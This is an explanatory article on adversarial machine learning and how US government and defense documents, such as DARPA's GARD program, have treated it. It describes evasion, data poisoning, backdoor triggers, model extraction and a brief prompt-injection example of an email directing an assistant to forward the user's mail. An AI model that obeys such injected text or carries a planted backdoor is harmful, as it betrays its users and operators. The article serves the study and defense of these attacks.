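# Adversarial machine learning in government and defense AI policy documents

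## What are adversarial attacks, and what does "robustness" mean?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defenses against them. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs labeled "stop sign" or "speed limit", and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until the model's outputs match the labels. A model that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier. A classifier can be very accurate on inputs that resemble its training data and still fail on an input designed to make it fail.

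Two groups gave early demonstrations of adversarial attacks in 2004, when they showed that a sender could alter a message to get it past a simple spam filter, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two other groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool a model, one of them for the deep neural networks behind modern image recognition. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a method that took little computation. It changed a large image classifier's answer by shifting each pixel by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and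 July 2024.

Governments began to address adversarial attacks in 2016, first in US research plans, then in defense programs, commission reports and cybersecurity guidance, and later in the European Union's AI Act. During this time, the word "robustness" came to be used for resistance to these attacks, though engineers had long used it for other properties as well.

### The main kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model in order to change its output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In one early demonstration, researchers printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake the wearer for someone else. The change can be visible, as it was on the frames, but it has to avoid attracting attention where the attacker uses it. In some fields even that matters little. Disguised malware, for example, has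 to get past the detector and still work.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself during training. In a 2008 attack on a spam filter, researchers added training messages that were marked as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to throw out real mail. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023), a guide published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes poisoning as one optimization problem nested inside another. The victim trains a model on good and bad samples together, and the attacker chooses the bad samples that will do the most damage to that model.

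A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them, and the resulting classifier put any picture with the patch into the category they had chosen. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, but Cavallaro and De Cristofaro distinguish backdoors from ordinary poisoning by the attacker's aim. Ordinary poisoning makes the model worse, which the owner may notice, whereas a backdoor attacker tries to keep the model accurate on clean data. A ministry that buys a model from a contractor will therefore not find the backdoor by testing the model on clean data.

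Other attackers want information. In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to copy it or learn its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues did this to several commercial online services. A privacy attack recovers information about the training data. For example, if a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an outsider who can establish that someone's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

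Prompt injection, the newest of these attacks, is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. For example, an email can contain a line telling the assistant that reads it to forward the user's other messages to the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data through the same channel.

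### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

No system can withstand every possible attacker. For example, an attacker who can rewrite a model's weights doesn't need specially crafted inputs. A claim of security therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one nobody can say what observation would disprove the claim of security.

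An attacker may want to cause any error or one specific error. The defender of a malware detector cares much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The attacker might be able to change pixels slightly, stick a patch on an object, or insert samples into a training set.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full access to the model's design and parameters, and can calculate which direction of change to each pixel does the most harm. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Anything in between is called "gray-box".

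Limiting attackers to querying a model protects it less than one might expect. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce a working adversarial example. An attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples with full access to it, and use them against the real target, since such examples often transfer between models. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that an attacker knows how the defense works. The other is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

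Attack results measured under different threat models are not comparable. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, the success rate of a targeted backdoor and the performance loss from an adversarial patch measure different risks. To interpret a report that an attack "succeeds 90 percent of the time," a reader needs to know what the attacker was allowed to do.

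### A formal definition, and an example by hand

For evasion there is a standard mathematical definition. Let f be the classifier, x an input, y its correct label, d a change to the input, and e a limit on the size of the change. The classifier is adversarially robust at x, up to size e, if

f(x + d) = y for every d whose size is at most e.

Researchers measure the size of a change to an input in several ways. For images, the most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, so e = 0.01 means that no pixel changes by more than 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the condition holds.

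Adversarial robustness requires the definition to hold for every d, including the worst case, so one bad d is enough to violate it. Ordinary accuracy is an average, which a few hundred random samples estimate well, but random testing can easily miss a rare failure. For a system that fails one time in a billion, Carlini and colleagues calculate that a tester who runs a million random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker does not sample at random.

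A small linear model shows how much difference that makes. Its input is an image of 100 by 100 gray pixels, which gives 10,000 features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it outputs "stop sign"; otherwise, it outputs "no stop sign". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign scores 0.8, well above zero.

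The attacker moves each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total drop is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. The score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the answer flips. The photograph looks the same as before, since 0.01 is between two and three steps on the usual 256-step gray scale. Any limit above 0.008 would have been enough to flip the answer.

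Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.01 (the square root of 10,000, times 0.0001). The margin is eighty times larger than that shift. A model can therefore pass any realistic amount of testing with random noise and still be fooled by a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

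The argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who showed that the shift grows as e times the average size of a weight times the number of features. When they tested it on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though at a much larger limit of 0.25, where people can still read the digits. They believed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly, but this explanation has held up less well. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that deep networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The example explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

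Even with e fixed, the measured result depends on how strong an attack the tester uses, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2025) tested an image model that scored 100% on clean pictures from ten categories. A quick one-step attack cut its score to 89.4%, and a multi-step attack under the same limit of 0.1 cut it to 8.4%.

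The definition also leaves out a good deal, including poisoning and attacks that use eyeglass frames or stickers on road signs, which are not small changes to every pixel. Carlini and colleagues call the small-change threat model "highly limited" and defend it mainly as an exercise. They argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although a model that passes may still fail against them too.

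### Three senses of robustness

In the broad sense, robustness means keeping acceptable performance when conditions change. The change can come from at least three sources.

Faults and accidents are one source of model failure. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes how cosmic rays and alpha particles can flip bits in the memory that holds a network's parameters. Engineers protect against this with error-correcting codes, which have long been used in computer hardware. With enough flipped bits, two ten-category image classifiers tested in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) fell to 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

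Conditions can also change after training, such as rain where the training pictures had sun, a different brand of scanner, or a population that has aged. The inputs then no longer look like the training data, even though nothing has broken and nobody means harm. Performance can drop sharply. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary classifier on tissue images. It scored 88.55% on clean test images and 24.89% on images altered by blur, noise, compression and similar damage.

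The third source is deliberate attack, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand it. An attack may be physically identical to an accident. A cosmic ray and an intruder can flip the same bit, but the intruder chooses which bit to flip, which makes it an attack rather than a fault. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites work in which chosen bit flips cut a network's accuracy by up to 99%. Researchers often distinguish only between adversarial and non-adversarial robustness. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), for example, groups sensor noise and bad weather together as non-adversarial.

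A classifier can be robust to changed conditions but not to deliberate attack. Mouton and colleagues trained one to detect pneumonia in small chest X-ray images. They altered each training image very slightly toward a randomly chosen diagnosis and relabeled it with that diagnosis. To a radiologist, the images looked unchanged and wrongly labeled, so the only useful signal left was a set of faint patterns that people cannot see, and the classifier learned those. Its accuracy on normal, correctly labeled test images was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did well on images with noise, blur and altered contrast, so a buyer who tested it only for changed conditions would have called it robust. Under deliberate attack, with no pixel changed by more than 4/255, its accuracy fell to zero.

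Adversarial training, the usual method of training against attacks, feeds the model adversarial examples with their correct labels. It does help against attacks, and the pneumonia classifier that the same researchers trained this way kept 73.85% accuracy under attack. Its effect under changed conditions is less predictable. On eye scans, it raised accuracy on damaged images from 27.72% to 60.90% but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 82.90% to 72.60%. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) cite a case in which an ordinary model scored 85.66% on photographs with severely altered contrast and an adversarially trained one scored only 55.29%. Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

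These are also artificial changes, made by software. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), methods that worked on artificial changes gave little or no consistent gain on real ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) still treats a trade-off between adversarial and distribution robustness as the normal case, with exceptions. Evidence of one kind of robustness is therefore poor evidence of another, and an official text that asks for "robustness" without naming the kind lets the developer choose the easiest test.

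### The kinds of official document

How much such vagueness matters depends on the document. Agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, issue research solicitations, which are calls for proposals that describe a problem and offer money for work on it. These bind only the winning teams, through the contracts that follow. Solicitations are therefore good evidence of an agency's concerns, but they show little about what anyone was required to do.

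An advisory report makes recommendations that its readers can adopt or ignore. The US National Security Commission on AI wrote for Congress and the president, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, writes for governments and industry. Legislators sometimes copy such recommendations into statute word for word.

Voluntary guidance is written for the people who build and run systems. NIST's work is the main American example, and Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their taxonomy lacks "the force or effect of law". Guidance can still become binding when a contract or a later rule requires a company to follow it.

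Technical standards are more exact. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, agree on requirements or test methods that a company can show it has met. Using a standard is normally also voluntary, but a company that follows a harmonised EU standard is presumed to comply with the law behind it, and most companies prefer that to making their own case for compliance.

Only law binds companies directly, as the EU AI Act does, and authorities can fine those that don't comply. But the Act's requirements are broad and leave much of the practical detail, including how a company should test against an attacker, to the standards.

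## How did adversarial attacks first reach government documents?

The early American documents on adversarial attacks were a research plan, a study by outside scientists, reports for Congress and the records of two workshops. They imposed no duties and drew most of their evidence from a few experiments.

### One paragraph in a research plan

In 2016, while working out a position on AI, the White House announced four workshops, asked the public for comments, and had an interagency task force draft a list of research that the federal government should fund. That October, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, released the resulting *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The fourth of the plan's seven strategies is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems.

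Most of Strategy 4 concerns failures that don't involve an attacker. The Council gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe: they operate in environments with too many possible states to test, they may keep learning after release, programmers may give them the wrong goals, and people use them in varying ways. One paragraph covers security against attacks, just before a passage on systems that might someday rewrite their own software.

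The paragraph opens by distinguishing robustness from security. The Council wrote that AI in critical systems "must be robust in order to handle accidents" and should also be secure against many kinds of intentional cyberattack. Its list of the standards that AI would need makes the same distinction, placing robustness under performance, with accuracy and reliability, and giving security a separate entry.

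The Council then named "adversarial machine learning" as a key research area. It described three ways to compromise a system: contaminating the training data, modifying the algorithms, and subtly changing an object so that the system fails to identify it. These cover poisoning and evasion but leave out model extraction and privacy attacks. The only example is "prosthetics that spoof facial recognition systems", which sounds much like the eyeglass frames that researchers had used to fool face recognition. The paragraph cites no source for the example and no research on attacks. Its only footnote leads to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which automated programs analyzed and countered cyberattacks.

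The citations come earlier, where the Council called for more investment in AI safety and security generally. They include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that designers did not intend, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the companion to a 2015 open letter whose vocabulary later spread through policy documents. The literature behind Strategy 4 was thus mostly about AI that goes wrong without an attacker, which fits the Council's use of "robust".

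The plan set no research agendas for individual agencies, as its cover letter explains, but it mattered because the people who wrote it worked for agencies that could act on it. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, co-chaired the task force. Its members included John Launchbury of DARPA and officials from the National Security Agency and NIST. Within four years DARPA and IARPA were both running programs on attacks against machine learning, and NIST had drafted a taxonomy of them. Those programs might have come about without the plan.

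### The panda at the Pentagon

Three months later, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the Pentagon's research office, described the same weakness. JASON is an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, often on sensitive matters. For this study, they heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and learned nothing about systems the Pentagon was developing. They therefore based their warning on published science rather than experience with military AI.

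JASON complained that the deep learning field had progressed rapidly but neglected the "ilities", the engineering term for qualities such as reliability and maintainability that decide whether a product is fit for long use. Its list included "fragility" and "attackability". The group called this neglect a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems, where someone must be accountable for what the system does.

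JASON doubted that time alone would solve the problem. Some areas of ordinary software grew from a craft into a rigorous engineering discipline, and the code of a neural network could do the same, but the network's behavior comes from millions or billions of learned parameters. Their values depend on the training data, the order in which the network processed it, and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on unusual inputs. Nobody can work out from the parameters how a network will respond to every possible input, so engineers can't verify it as they verify a compiler.

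To illustrate this, JASON reprinted a demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. It classified a second image, which looks like colored static, as a nematode (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence. The researchers multiplied the static by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. People still see the same panda, but the network classified the result as a gibbon, a small ape, with 99.3% confidence.

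JASON explained why the network labeled a panda as a gibbon differently from the researchers who had produced the result. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the almost linear behavior of networks. JASON described an unimaginably complicated space of images with "pockets" that the network gets wrong, and said military systems probably could not tolerate this kind of mistake. Its account makes the failure sound like bad luck because it omits that someone had calculated the static to cause the error. With random static of the same strength, the network would almost certainly still have labeled the image a panda.

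JASON therefore advised the Pentagon to support a discipline of AI engineering with a particular focus on the "ilities", and made no separate recommendation about attackers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that publicized the study, quoted the list of "ilities", including "attackability", but described the obstacle as the difficulty of validating AI for safety and reliability.

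The Council cited work on catastrophic risks from future AI systems, whereas JASON wrote that most computer scientists found talk of existential threats "at best uninformed". Adversarial attacks could interest both despite this difference, because the evidence concerned existing systems.

### Two versions for Congress

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, explained adversarial attacks to members in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). The report covers the attacks under a separate heading, "AI Exploitation", and its summary describes AI as "vulnerable to unique forms of manipulation".

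The analysts put the panda in a different section, "Predictability", next to a photograph that an AI system had wrongly captioned "a young boy is holding a baseball bat", an ordinary error that involved no attacker. The photograph came from a presentation by Launchbury, the DARPA member of the 2016 task force. The panda came from *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a January 2017 report by Andy Ilachinski of CNA, a research center that works for the Navy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Ilachinski (2020) describes it as a report of more than 300 pages on the challenges facing the Defense Department as it pursues AI. Two defense studies had thus printed the panda in January 2017, and it reached Congress third-hand fifteen months later.

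The analysts wrote that researchers had combined the panda with "some random distortion", but the distortion was not random. A member of Congress who read that description would conclude that AI fails on slightly noisy pictures, a problem that better cameras might fix.

The analysts did discuss attackers under "AI Exploitation", where they described two experiments. In one, researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign, which caused a classifier to misclassify it as a speed limit sign. In the other, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) caused a classifier to label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter. The analysts noted that the stop-sign researchers had access to the training data and the algorithm and that the MIT team had neither. This distinction is the beginning of a threat model, which the Council and JASON had not offered. The analysts were less exact about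 the target, placing the stop-sign classifier "on a self-driving vehicle" although the researchers had trained it themselves and did not attack a car on the market.

The Congressional Research Service revised the report in January 2019. It kept all three experiments but changed the advice and some of the wording around the experiments.

| Passage | April 2018 | January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | AI "is" unpredictable and vulnerable to manipulation | AI "may" be unpredictable or vulnerable |
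| Panda | "Random distortion" | Still "random distortion", now with the 99.3% figure |
| Stop sign | Classifier on a "self-driving" vehicle | Classifier on a "semiautonomous" vehicle |
| Machine guns | The same trick could turn a tank into an antelope | No tank or antelope |
| Advice | Make cybersecurity a primary concern; perhaps train operators to watch for attacks | Data security, cybersecurity, and testing and evaluation |

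The change in advice matters most. Training operators makes sense if they look at the picture, because a person will recognize the stop sign or the tank and can overrule the software. But the military wants image recognition largely because it has more footage than people can watch. The same report describes a fleet of more than 11,000 drones, each recording more than three football seasons' worth of video a day. If the software labels a tank as an antelope, an operator who sees only the flagged images never sees the tank. Testing and data security do not depend on an operator seeing the image.

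The number of potential targets was also likely to grow as the Pentagon spent more on AI. In a further update that November, the Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's unclassified AI investments at $927 million for fiscal year 2020, up from just over $600 million in 2016.

### The intelligence agencies hold a workshop

In December 2018, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for a workshop in Berkeley, California, organized by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. According to *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019), the sponsor's representative, David Isaacson, opened the event by saying that advances in adversarial attacks and anomalies had high-level implications for national security. He said that Congress had taken notice, especially because of fake images and videos made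 with machine learning, and that there was more digital information than people could vet.

"Adversarial attacks" had two meanings at the National Academies workshop. The *Workshop Agenda* lists two speakers in the session with that title, Matthew Turek of DARPA and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College. Both talked about detecting manipulated images and video, such as deepfakes, which deceive people rather than models. Attacks on models came up mainly in later sessions. When an official of this period reported that Congress was worried about adversarial attacks, Congress may have been worried about fake videos.

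Anish Athalye of MIT, who had been on the team behind the machine-gun experiment, spoke about attacks on models. He addressed the doubt that adversarial examples might not work outside the laboratory, where a camera sees an object from changing angles and in changing light. Athalye acknowledged that ordinary image changes can break an attack. But an attacker who knows the likely range of angles and lighting, though not the exact conditions, can search for a single pattern that fools the model across that range. Athalye showed a solid object, designed with this method, that a classifier misidentified however he turned it.

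Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, a coauthor of the stop-sign experiment, presented altered signs that still worked at different distances and angles. She told the workshop that researchers had proposed more than 100 defenses in 18 months and that none was sufficient. She also described a privacy attack that recovers credit card and Social Security numbers by querying a language model trained on people's emails. Both attack experiments that the Congressional Research Service had chosen thus had a coauthor on the program.

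Rama Chellappa of the University of Maryland, who chaired the planning committee, thought Athalye's conclusions were too negative. He wanted researchers to describe when systems work as well as when they fail, and said that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone who knew the time-series models of the 1970s. He also suggested that many of the problems could disappear if a forensic examiner worked alongside the algorithm. That is a good answer for a single disputed photograph in a court case, but a weaker one for the sponsor, which had more material than people could look at.

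Participants also disagreed about what research to reward. One said that academics got more credit for attacks than for defenses. Another replied that journals and conferences had published many weak defenses and that the field needed more effective attacks to expose them. The workshop made no formal recommendations, but the organizers asked speakers to identify technologies that could guide the intelligence community's future investments.

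Some of the people connected to the workshop had been involved with the subject since 2016. Matheny, by then at Georgetown University, sat on the National Academies board that convened it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had coauthored one of the safety papers cited in the 2016 plan, sat on another board listed in the proceedings. Both men also served on the National Security Commission on AI.

### How much can a real attacker do?

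Speakers at another National Academies workshop, reported in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), paid more attention to the limits on attackers. Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology described how his team had fooled a computer worm detector by sending fake network traffic along with the real attack, which corrupted the data the detector learned from.

Lee was less worried about images. He said an attacker may get a truck classified as a dog by altering a few pixels, but ordinary image compression can remove such fine detail without visible loss. He concluded that practical conditions may limit what attackers can do and that research should account for them. Athalye's method is a reason not to rely on compression alone, because an attacker who expects compression can try to allow for it when calculating which pixels to change.

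Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University made a similar point about malware. Researchers often model an attacker who can change any feature a detector measures, subject to a penalty. A real attacker has to edit a file so that it evades the detector and still does its damage. One attack that does this adds harmless-looking content to a part of a PDF that PDF readers ignore. This is closer than the panda image to what a defender of a government network would face.

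David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, pointed out that attackers can target the incoming data, the preparation of that data, the computer chips, and the stage at which people use the results, as well as the model itself. He said nobody had useful metrics for the end-to-end robustness of such a system. A buyer who asked for a robust system therefore had no agreed way to measure whether the supplier had delivered one.

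### A working group lists the gaps

In its 2018 AI strategy, released in summary form in February 2019, the Pentagon also promised to invest in AI systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure" and to pioneer new approaches to testing. "Robust" and "secure" appear as separate goals, as they had in the 2016 plan.

Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) quoted that promise in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence* when they introduced the Adversarial AI Working Group, a forum where defense and intelligence organizations could share work and avoid duplicating it. The writers came from Army research centers, the National Security Agency, the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but the paper gave their own views rather than official policy.

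The group chose three topics. "AI Trusted Robustness" covered the overlap between adversarial robustness and trustworthy AI. For this topic, Shipp and colleagues borrowed a list of six qualities from the consulting firm Deloitte. "AI System Security" meant protecting the model and everything around it. The third was how weaknesses differ between types of model.

The evidence had changed since 2016. Shipp and colleagues cited research on attacks directly and did not use the panda or stop sign examples. One of their examples is a program that monitors a computer network and keeps learning what normal traffic looks like. In a "boiling frog" attack, an attacker feeds it gradually odder traffic, never odd enough to raise an alarm, until it classifies malicious activity as normal. Another example involves software agents that learn by trial and error. In a simulated race, one agent made its rival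 malfunction just by falling down in unusual ways.

They also cited evidence that some attacks are less reliable than they look. Simple changes to the training procedure can make a poisoning attack fail, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence of the risk to a real system. They wanted researchers to choose targets at random, report whether results are statistically significant, and give every attack the same budget, measured as the share of training data the attacker may corrupt.

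Shipp and colleagues listed research gaps that were more specific than anything the Council or JASON had asked for. Most research on defenses covered only the model and neglected earlier stages, such as data collection, where poisoning happens. Defenses that worked well on images and spam had limited success on network traffic. Researchers had not sufficiently studied how to evaluate a model's security, or which defense addresses which risk. Shipp and colleagues credited DARPA and IARPA with leading the research across the defense and intelligence agencies. They named four programs already under way: DARPA's GARD, on defenses against deception; DARPA's Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI; and IARPA's TrojAI, on backdoors.

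## What did DARPA's GARD program attempt and deliver?

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a DARPA program to defend machine learning against deliberate attack. DARPA announced it in February 2019, planned to start work that December, and wound it down in 2024. Its managers wanted to replace defenses that stopped one known attack with defenses that stopped whole classes of attacks. The program produced a shared set of testing tools and some stronger defenses, but not the theory needed to guarantee robustness.

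IARPA ran a parallel program on backdoors, TrojAI, and published its final report in January 2026. In 2025, DARPA launched SABER to attack the military's own AI systems and find their vulnerabilities.

### A stop sign and an arms race

The only example in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the press release that announced GARD, is the stop-sign experiment. DARPA wrote that machine learning "used by a self-driving car" had read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and that in a real attack the car would accelerate past the sign. The classifier was the researchers' own, not a self-driving car's. The Congressional Research Service had already made the same mistake, and Bruce Draper, who took over GARD shortly before work began, repeated it in 2023 on a podcast, the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. In his version, one sticker was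 enough to make a self-driving car misread the sign.

Draper cared about civilian cars because an enemy who could make privately owned self-driving cars crash could tie up a whole city without attacking a military target. DARPA therefore wanted defenses in commercial products as well as in weapons, so it made GARD's research public.

Hava Siegelmann, the first program manager, said in the press release that engineers had "rushed ahead" with machine learning and paid little attention to its weaknesses. Six days later, DARPA's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race that defenders were losing. Researchers would build a defense against a published attack, and others would then find an attack that got around it. DARPA said the field was growing pessimistic and that some recent theory suggested attacks on deep networks were inevitable.

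DARPA saw promise in adversarial training. It protected against any method of finding a harmful change, as long as the change stayed within a set size. But it was slow, and it worked only for the kind of change engineers had chosen in advance. For example, a model trained against tiny changes to every pixel can still fail against a sticker placed on an object.

Siegelmann wanted a defense more like an immune system, which recognizes an attack, defeats it and remembers it for next time. In the press release, she said machine learning must be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

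### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted theory, general defenses and a realistic way to test them, and it divided the work into two technical areas. Teams in the first area worked on theory, defenses or both. A single team in the second would build the testbed. No organization could win contracts in both areas, so no organization would evaluate its own defenses.

The plan covered 48 months in three phases. Every defense team had to protect models that handle still images and models that handle video, sound or both. In the first phase, each model had one sensor. The second phase added more sensors of the same kind, such as a pair of cameras. The third combined different kinds of sensors and called for defenses that adapt during an attack.

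The solicitation set out an unusually broad threat model. It included white-box attackers, black-box attackers, and "blind" attackers, who cannot query the model and must rely on attacks that transfer from another model. Attackers could poison the training data, alter the input, or alter the physical scene. DARPA considered physical attacks especially important because many defenses protect only images that are already digital.

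DARPA would not fund GARD work on privacy attacks, ordinary cybersecurity, or robustness to general noise. It excluded general noise on the ground that an attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never arise by chance. "Robustness" in the program's name therefore meant resistance to an attacker, whereas the National Science and Technology Council had used "robust" in the 2016 research plan for systems that cope with accidents.

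Military systems and military data were off limits too, since DARPA ran GARD as basic research. The teams could not invent attacks to test their defenses and had to rely on published ones, which the testbed team could adapt to new settings. The obvious weakness of this rule is that a defense can beat every published attack and still fail against an attacker who studies how it works. Carlini and colleagues had advised defenders to plan for such attackers.

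Draper counted about 15 partners, with universities doing most of the work. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology formed one team, in an effort Intel called "multimillion-dollar." They worked on coherence, meaning whether a detected object fits its surroundings and the video frames before and after it. If a stop sign turns into a speed limit sign for two frames and then back again, something is probably wrong.

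The solicitation gives no total budget. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal year 2024, the program's last, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

### How to score a defense

DARPA also had to decide what counted as success. Its two main scores use four measurements of a model's accuracy:

- N: no attack and no defense
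- P: under attack, with no defense
- B: under attack, with an existing defense
- M: under attack, with the new GARD defense

The first score is (M − P) / (N − P), the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The second is (M − P) / (B − P), which compares the new defense with the existing one.

Suppose a model scores 90% normally and 10% under attack. An existing defense raises the score under attack to 38%, and a new one raises it to 66%. The new defense recovers 56 of the 80 lost points, so its first score is 0.7. The existing defense recovers 28 points, so the new defense's second score is 56/28, or 2. In GARD's second phase, a defense tested on images had to exceed 0.7 on the first score and 2 on the second.

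By the third phase, DARPA wanted a first score above 0.95 for images, sound and video, and a second score above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. No defense can recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so a second score above 100 is possible only where the existing defense recovers less than 1% of it. DARPA evidently thought that existing defenses for sound and video barely worked. Even the final target of 0.95 allowed some attacks to succeed, so DARPA never required a literal guarantee.

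DARPA warned its teams about a simpler measure, N − M, the accuracy still missing with the defense in place. A team could get a good score with a weak defense by testing it against a weak attack, which does little damage even without a defense. DARPA also wanted to know how much computing, time and energy each defense used, since one that takes a minute per image is too slow for a moving vehicle.

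### The testbed and the Toolbox

DARPA released GARD's testing tools to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). The central one is Armory, a virtual testbed. A tester chooses a scenario, which includes the data, the model's task and the attack, and adds the defense. Armory then runs the attack, and the tester compares the model's accuracy with and without the attack. The tester can change the scenario and rerun it to check whether the defense worked only under the original conditions.

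Armory gets many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library with a permissive license. IBM researchers described the toolbox in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), before GARD began, and GARD teams later expanded it. It works with deep networks and older methods such as decision trees. It also covers model extraction and privacy attacks, which GARD did not fund.

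Draper intended the Toolbox for developers, who can attack their own model while they build it and add current defenses. Armory was meant for people who test a finished system, perhaps one bought from a contractor. At the 2019 workshop on cybersecurity, Martinez had said nobody had useful metrics for the robustness of a whole system. Armory gave buyers a common testing procedure, though a result still applies only to the attacks and scenarios the tester ran.

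Google contributed a set of practice defenses that don't work. Each is based on a common defense idea and has a known flaw, and researchers learn to evaluate defenses by finding that flaw. DARPA had seen many teams believe that a defense worked against a range of attacks, but the defense then failed when someone changed the attack slightly. Draper compared the approach to cryptography, where specialists publish their methods and invite others to break them.

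### Sixty printed patches

The fourth release was a set of photographs. Most researchers had tested attacks by changing pixels digitally, but an attacker outside a military base or a parking garage is more likely to print something and put it where a camera will see it. In *APRICOT* (2019), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, tested how well such printed attacks work.

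They targeted three object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and name them. They designed patches to make a detector report an object that wasn't there. For each of ten objects, including a person, a suitcase and an apple, they made a round and a square patch against each detector, 60 in all. They designed each patch to work at many sizes and rotations, using the method Athalye had presented to the National Academies, and printed it ten inches across. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers took the patches to public places and used their phones to take 1,011 photographs of them, from whatever distance and angle they liked.

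The patches worked much less well when printed and photographed than when pasted digitally into images. With a digital patch, the detector it was made for reported the intended object 23% to 50% of the time, depending on the detector, compared with 3% to 17% for a printed patch. Across all the patches, the three detectors more often reported a false object of any kind, doing so 65% to 77% of the time with digital patches and 17% to 38% of the time with printed ones.

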